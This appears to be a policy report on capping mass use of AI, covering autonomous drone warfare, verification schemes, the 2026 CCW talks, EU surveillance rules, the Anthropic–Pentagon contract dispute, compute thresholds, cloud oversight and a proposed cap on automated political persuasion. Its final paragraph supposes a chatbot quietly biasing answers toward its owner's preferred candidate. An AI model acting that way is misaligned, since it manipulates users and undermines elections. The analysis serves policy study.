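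Armies also see benefits in AI. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang (2025) lists faster analysis of information, possibly more accurate targeting and fewer soldiers in danger. However, Chang worries that leaders may go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own people, that fighting at machine speed leaves less time to stop an escalation, and that cheap AI weapons could let small states and armed groups carry out operations they previously couldn't.

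Ukraine has shown why an army under pressure wants autonomy. President Zelensky said in October 2024 that the country could make four million drones a year. Most of those at the front are cheap and carry a camera and a small bomb, and a pilot steers each one, usually by radio. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so both armies have added software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington research institute CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of almost seven. A country with fewer soldiers than its enemy will not readily give up that advantage.

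A cap on the number of drones launched would not prevent the software from increasing the number of hits. By the same figures, an army limited to 1,000 launches a month would score about 150 hits without the software and 750 with it.

Millions of drones have not caused a massacre on Russell's scale, mainly because pilots have aimed most of them at soldiers and vehicles. But in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and called the attacks crimes against humanity. Each of these attacks needed a pilot, and Russell is concerned about what attackers with the same intention could do without pilots.

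#### Human approval as a scale limit

Chang describes the American military's three degrees of human control over weapons. With a human in the loop, a person authorises each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts unless a person overrides it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

Requiring a human in the loop, who must approve each target, limits the scale of attacks without setting a numerical cap. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one operator can approve 120 targets an hour, and approving a million would take more than 8,000 hours. Having a human on the loop, who supervises attacks and can intervene, does not limit scale in this way, because one person cannot follow hundreds of simultaneous attacks closely enough to stop the wrong ones.

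Requiring a person to approve each strike slows an army only if each approval takes time. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. At that pace one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. A treaty could set a minimum time for each decision, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't oblige a person to approve each target.

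### What verification could count

Lamberth and Scharre propose four ways of checking a limit on military AI. Each counts something different and leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it would count | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting software | Weapons whose software can choose targets | Change the software after the inspectors leave |
| Limiting physical features | Armed drones below a set size, weight or payload | Store drones and explosives apart, or convert civilian drones |
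| Regulating behaviour | Incidents in which a weapon does something forbidden | Alter the behaviour with an update, or claim that a person gave the order |
| Limiting computing hardware | Specialised chips, or large collections of them | Use ordinary commercial chips, or a model that someone else trained |

Inspecting software poses the usual problem that a state may reveal weaknesses while proving compliance. Lamberth and Scharre hope that engineers will find ways to confirm how a program behaves without disclosing the program itself. To prevent or detect later changes, states could permanently fix the permitted code in a chip, or attach devices that alert inspectors to any update. But if an army improved its software for innocent reasons on the eve of a war, the device would send an alert, and the enemy might take this as a breach.

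Size and weight are much easier to check, and a limit on them directly addresses Russell's argument. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones that take up less than 20 litres when packed. A 40-foot container holds about 67,000 litres, so it could carry at most about 3,400 legal weapons instead of a million. But the rule would also outlaw many of the small piloted drones Ukraine depends on. If negotiators exempted piloted drones to win Ukraine's support, inspectors would again have to tell a piloted drone from an autonomous one that looks the same. Workshops near the front have also shown how quickly people can turn a commercial drone into a weapon, so the limit would restrain factories better than improvisers, which is tolerable if the aim is to limit scale.

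Rules on behaviour suit machines that other countries can watch. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of autonomous naval vessels. States could agree how close these vessels may come to other ships and how they must signal before using force, and could check compliance without seeing the program. In a land war the evidence is poorer. A drone that keeps following a moving vehicle after losing its radio link must be steering itself, but investigators may not be able to tell from the wreck whether a person chose the vehicle. Some uses leave no outward sign. For example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can observe whether the other complies.

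Limits on computing hardware are a poor way to restrict drones, because the chip that steers a drone is small and similar to those in commercial products. They are more useful against mass surveillance, because a system that analyses a whole country's camera footage, calls and messages needs data centres for as long as it runs.

### The Geneva decision and the Pentagon's plans

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty to which they added a ban on blinding lasers. All 128 members have to agree, the same requirement that led campaigners to negotiate the landmine ban elsewhere. In the autumn of 2026, many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a group of seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations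 and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair a CCW committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. The members asked a group of government experts to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they will wait until the draft exists to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

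The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

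The Swiss description is generous. After more than ten years of discussion, governments have agreed to write something down, and either the United States or Russia can block the text in 2028 as easily as it blocked the mandate in 2026. The unsettled legal status may matter less than campaigners fear, since informal restraint has sometimes held and binding treaties have often failed. A bigger weakness is that neither country has shown much interest in accepting limits. The public debate is also mostly about human control and legal force, with little discussion of quantities.

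Meanwhile the United States is reorganising its forces around these weapons. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which a new command to unite the military's drone efforts would be operating by 1 October 2027, 15 months before the experts' term ends. Lamberth and Scharre note that states find it easier to ban weapons their armies do not yet rely on, as they did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. By the time a draft reaches the members, at least one large army may have built its plans around autonomous drones.

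A central command could also make a limit easier to keep. Armies seldom used gas without permission partly because commanders controlled the stocks, and an organisation that buys and assigns autonomous drones would at least know how many it has. But drones are useful to small units, and if the command hands them out widely, it will lose much of that control.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the consensus forum, as Canada and its partners did with the 1997 mine ban. But stigma would be less effective than it was then, because the military value of drones is rising and several of Russia's neighbours, feeling threatened, have recently withdrawn from the mine ban.

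### Watching a whole population

The threat of retaliation does little to restrain governments that use AI to monitor their own citizens, because foreign armies aren't harmed and have no reason to retaliate. Courts, legislators and voters have to enforce limits on this monitoring, but they are weakest in the countries where surveillance is heaviest.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules so far, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply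 within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

The Act's limit depends mainly on the word "untargeted", which separates searching for particular people from collecting everyone's faces. This is a more natural boundary than a maximum number of faces would be, and a police force can understand it without statistical expertise.

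The Act has wide exemptions. It does not apply to systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state would most likely run a mass surveillance programme for one of those purposes. Its ban on live identification covers only biometric features, such as faces, so it does not cover tracking people by their phones or number plates. With an authorisation, police may also run targeted searches of recorded footage, which can be only minutes old.

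National authorities must report the number of authorisations to the European Commission each year, but this number is a poor measure of scale because one authorisation may cover a quiet street or a railway station. London's Metropolitan Police, which the Act does not bind, scanned more than 3 million faces in about 200 deployments in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. That is about 15,000 faces per deployment and more than 3,000 per arrest, which a count of authorisations would not have shown.

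Auditors could count the people whose data a system processes and check that count against the computing power the system uses. At current prices, an agency that used AI to monitor every security camera in a large country would struggle to hide the expense from the legislators who approve its budget. This check weakens as computing prices fall, and it works only where legislators can see the intelligence budget.

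### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies a government's AI might restrain it when neither law nor retaliation does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal court's opinion at length, describes how Anthropic tried to do this in 2026. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still forbade them to use its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

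On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

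#### The arguments

The Pentagon holds that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael also worried that a supplier able to change a model's weights and safeguards might disable it at a bad moment. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the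 forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

Anthropic replied that it had stated its restrictions openly and had no back door or "kill switch" in Claude. It also objected to the Pentagon's use of supply-chain laws, which exist to protect the government from sabotage. A customer who dislikes a contract can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. In its latest petition, Anthropic says the appeal court's reading of the law gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

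The two sides disagreed less about surveillance than their statements suggested, except over what the law already forbids. American intelligence officials acknowledged in a report declassified in 2023 that agencies buy commercial data on very large numbers of people, including location records. Much of this is legal without a warrant. An agency could use a model to analyze such data on millions of Americans and stay within "any lawful use", while a ban on mass surveillance might prevent it. However, the contract did not publicly define how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", and it protected only Americans.

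#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first designation. She wrote that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she also barred the administration from enforcing rules that cut the company off from the federal government.

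On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the buyer needs, whatever their motive. It dismissed the kill-switch point because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor honestly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

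The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Appeals in both cases could take years.

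#### What a supplier can enforce

The contract terms did little to limit the state. They kept one company's models out of two uses, but the government had another supplier the same day. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be harder to get around, but only until open-weight models can do the same work. The government would also have strong reasons to break up such an agreement.

Even if Anthropic won the case, a supplier's limits on military use would be hard to enforce. A supplier can enforce a limit only if it can see how the customer uses the product or can withdraw it. An army has good reason to distrust a supplier with either power, whether the supplier opposes an atrocity or a war the army considers just. The same distrust keeps armies from admitting weapons inspectors, and a private firm has less claim to their trust than an international body. If the supplier has neither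 power, the limit depends on the customer's honesty.

Legislation would avoid part of this problem, since it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from and courts could interpret it. By Parnell's account, a law against both uses would not prohibit anything the department wants to do. The Pentagon could still object to a ban on autonomous weapons if Russia and China did not adopt one too, but that objection does not apply to a limit on how many Americans the Pentagon may watch.

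## Limits on mass use of AI by large firms

Some laws already regulate companies according to their scale. European Union rules depend on how many users a platform has and how much computing power was used to train a model, and California's depend on computing power and revenue. None of these laws caps how much a company may use AI, but they show what regulators can measure and which firms a cap would probably cover.

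### How existing laws measure size

Article 33 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission adjusts the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. Companies count their own users and must update the number at least every six months, according to the Commission's *DSA* page on very large platforms.

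Once the Commission designates a service, the company must assess the service's risks every year, including risks to elections. It must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data. A service loses its designation only after a full year below 45 million users.

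Someone who opens an app once a month counts the same as someone who spends five hours a day on it. The count also covers a chatbot only to the extent that it works as a platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2025.

The *EU AI Act* instead focuses on the model. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it lets the European Commission designate models below that line. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce risks, report serious incidents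 and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

The business-user test is the closest the Act comes to measuring use, but it counts only customers. A bank running 100,000 copies of a model counts as one customer, the same as a bakery with one chatbot.

California's law places extra duties on AI developers that exceed thresholds for both training compute and revenue. GovBuddy's *SB 53* gives the full text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later changes. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and send the state a summary, normally every three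 months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the maximum fine about every 13 minutes.

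One provision of SB 53 comes close to regulating the quantity of use. The safety framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a frontier model or uses it "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". A company that follows its framework may run as many copies of a model as it likes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safety practices and having the state check their claims. Similar laws in New York and Illinois also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

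### Why training compute is a weak threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes the training that follows the initial phase. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

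Under SB 53, most of those Claude models are not frontier models. The law doesn't require a transparency report on them, and it only encourages developers to report incidents involving them. Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer, since a single model above the threshold is enough. A rival whose models all stayed below the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable or widely used those models were.

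The European threshold is ten times lower and catches more models, but algorithmic progress also makes it less effective over time. If the operations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now could be matched with about 10^25 in two years. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

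backslashN worries that Kaplan's figures undermine international agreements that depend on watching large training clusters. The worry is reasonable, though less urgent for small actors than for mid-sized firms. At typical efficiency, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 290 days for 10^26 operations, so training such a model remains far out of a small group's reach. With two years of the same algorithmic progress, those chips could train an equally capable model in about a month.

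Developers are looking for better measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more capable afterwards.

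Training compute and loss are measured before a model is used, so they don't reflect how much it is used. A company could train one modest model and run it on every chip it owns.

### What else a law could count

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people a service reaches | Heavy use by a few customers, and agents that work without an audience |
| Revenue | Who can afford to comply | Free products, and start-ups living on investors' money |
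| Inference compute | Total running of models, including longer reasoning | What the models are doing |
| Running agents | Roughly how much work the models do at once | How hard each agent works, and agents that start other agents |

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, since accountants already audit it. It separates large firms from small ones fairly well but is a poor guide to harm. Inference compute tracks the amount of use most closely, but better chips and smaller models let a firm do more within the same cap, as the calculation of copies per chip showed. A count of agents avoids that problem but needs a rule for whether an agent that starts 50 helpers counts as one agent or 51.

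A sensible law would use different measures for different purposes. It could use revenue to determine which firms it covers, and inference compute to trigger reports and audits. Any cap could limit something closely tied to the harm, such as the number of people a firm watches or contacts.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track what it uses its computing power for. It would log the hours used, chip type, model and customer account for every job on its chips. Software and staff would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, 64% of a company's computing power goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Anthropic already publishes its allocation of computing power as one of three measures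 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Dean and Larsen designed their method to slow the development of new models, and it would need another set of categories to limit use. The two aims can also conflict. In their example of a slowdown, the share of computing power spent on capabilities research falls to 20%, while the share spent on serving customers rises to 51%. A company that complied would develop new models more slowly but more than double its deployment of existing ones.

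The same tension affects the first American state bill that would cap an amount. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California on 7 December 2026 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). It would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security, according to *RTFB* by Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill. These limits apply to building models, but the bill might still make a later limit on use easier to enforce, since companies would have to sort their computing power by purpose.

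### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

Many AI companies and most of their customers rent chips in data centres owned by cloud providers. These providers can therefore see large deployments that regulators cannot. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that the providers could keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules.

Providers would first have to know who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who train large models that could help with hacking. The proposal had not become a final rule when the administration changed a year later.

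Providers can easily notice large workloads because they bill for every chip. Training is also recognisable, since thousands of chips must work in step and constantly exchange data. Inference is harder to recognise because it consists of many small, independent jobs, which a customer can spread over several providers and dozens of accounts. Regulators would need each provider to report its larger customers, and would then have to add up the reports, much as the OPCW adds up national totals.

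Providers can cut off a customer's deployment. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, saying it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. One provider's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the unit, but an effective limit must also apply at the customer's next provider.

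#### Objections

A provider can protect customers' privacy by counting only chips and tokens, but those counts usually don't show whether a customer is running a surveillance system or a shopping assistant. Hospitals and law firms pay for services that keep no record of their requests, and Dean and Larsen's log leaves out transcripts for such customers. A reasonable compromise would be to require declarations and inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only from customers whose use exceeds a high threshold.

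**Small and foreign providers.** A rule for only the largest cloud companies could push customers toward smaller ones. This would matter little for a deployment of 100,000 chips, which a small provider cannot host, unless the customer could divide the work among several providers. Foreign providers are the bigger gap, because a firm in a country outside the agreement could rent chips to anyone. Chip export controls would limit only how many it could offer.

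**Firms' own machines.** Google and Meta run their models in their own data centres, so some of the largest users are their own providers. Checks on their use would have to rely on outside auditors, chip makers' sales records and electricity bills instead of an independent provider. Dean and Larsen list the use of computing power that a company's logs don't record among the attacks that worry them most, because staff can gradually start doing this without planning to deceive anyone.

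### Why a firm might accept a limit

Suppose five firms each earn $100 million a year from a harmful use of AI. If one stops, it loses the $100 million and the other four can take its customers, so the harm may hardly fall. If all five stop together, most of the harm disappears, at least until customers can do the same work with open-weight models. Each firm would rather the others stopped than stop itself.

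Liability changes this calculation especially for large firms, because they have enough money to be worth suing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits, and that liability is not enough without regulation. Liability alone is especially inadequate for mass use. If a deployment does $2 of harm to each of 50 million people, the total is $100 million, but nobody will sue over $2. A class action or a public regulator can combine the claims, but only if someone can prove what the system did to each person.

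Employees and customers can also press for restraint. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will please their new employer. This pressure works best on practices that staff know and care about, which probably excludes an unannounced increase in automated sales calls.

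Most large developers' usage policies already forbid some harmful uses, including political manipulation, but they don't limit the amount of use. The companies can enforce these policies by closing customers' accounts, but no outsider enforces them against the companies, which can rewrite them at any time. Joint pledges have similar weaknesses. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, without any numerical targets or penalties.

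Legal duties can have a stronger effect than lawmakers planned. In 2025, Google and Meta, two of the largest sellers of political advertising, stopped selling it in the EU before new transparency rules took effect. The rules set no cap on sales, but the companies considered them too burdensome. Their withdrawal removed a legitimate way for small parties to reach voters.

### Agreement among rivals

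A handful of firms should find it easier to agree on limits than 193 states would. Five firms form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while 193 states form more than 18,000. Firms can also sign contracts that courts enforce, and they can let the same auditor inspect all of them without exposing military secrets, which inspections of an army would do. If one firm broke the agreement, the others could resume the restricted practice, so reciprocity would work much as it does between armies.

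The main obstacle is that such an agreement may violate competition law. A joint promise to sell less of something is a classic cartel arrangement because it tends to raise prices. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production" among those it prohibits.

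Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States for competitors who agree to limit competition. A society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European law leaves more room for such agreements. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, because the savings for buyers and the environmental benefits outweighed the loss of choice. An agreement to cap mass surveillance products might pass a similar test, but a general cap on inference probably would not, since it would reduce a huge range of harmless services.

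Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the problem because each company would adopt the limits individually. American firms can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they may lobby together for a law. A law is the safest route because it removes the need for an agreement and binds even firms that would have refused to sign one.

Even a lawful agreement among American firms would leave out the Chinese open-weight developers, so it would work only if China's government cooperated or if the restricted use were hard to carry out without a large firm's help.

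### A cap on automated persuasion

Automated political persuasion shows why that last condition matters. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that conversations with AI models changed the political views of British participants. The methods used to train and prompt a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did, so a threshold on training compute would be a poor way to find the most persuasive systems.

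**Definition.** Suppose a law limits each political sponsor to 1 billion tokens a month of automated persuasion across all AI companies. The definition could start from the EU's rules on political advertising, which cover messages designed to influence an election or voting behaviour. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out requirements for limits on AI research that also fit here. A definition should hold up when companies relabel their work, experts should mostly agree on how it applies, and wrongly including an activity is better than wrongly leaving one out. The law could therefore count everything a political sponsor's account generates for the public, except what the sponsor shows has another purpose. Sponsors using less than 100 million tokens a month would be exempt.

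If the model writes 2,500 tokens in a conversation, the exemption allows 40,000 conversations a month and the cap allows 400,000. One conversation with each of 50 million voters would take 125 billion tokens, or 125 times the cap. AI companies would have to identify sponsors, log each sponsor's tokens and report the counts to a regulator, who would add up the totals.

An audit of the company's overall computing power would not find a breach, because the campaign would use far less than the audit's margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI produced perhaps 570 trillion tokens a month in late 2025, so the whole campaign to 50 million voters would be about 0.02% of one month's output. Dean and Larsen hope to limit the error in their own method to about 6% with stronger auditing. Auditors would therefore have to check individual accounts.

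**Evasion.** A sponsor could split the work among 125 front groups, or describe it as voter education. It could also write one message and send it to a million people, which uses almost no tokens. The easiest way to evade the limits is to avoid the large firms and run a model on rented chips. By Epoch AI's figures for short requests, one modern chip produces about 5,600 tokens a second, so nine chips could hold all 50 million conversations in a month. Renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $26,000. A small group would run them less efficiently, but it could clearly afford the computing power.

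The cap works better against sustained persuasion. A daily conversation with each of the 50 million people would take about 260 chips running continuously, and ten times as many if the model wrote ten times as much. Reaching all those people every day would be harder than getting the chips, because the sponsor would need millions of phone numbers or accounts, or an app that people already open each morning. Large firms are hard to replace as a source of that access.

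A better cap would count the people a sponsor contacts and apply to the platforms and phone networks that deliver the messages. Very large platforms already count their users and assess risks to elections under the Digital Services Act. Encrypted messages and fake accounts would hide some of the traffic, but a campaign that reached tens of millions of people would be hard to hide from them.

Neither version of the cap covers a company that persuades people on its own behalf. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could slightly favour its owner's preferred candidate in every relevant answer, with no sponsor to register and no increase in tokens. To detect this bias, a regulator would have to test the chatbot's answers by asking it the same questions about rival candidates thousands of times.
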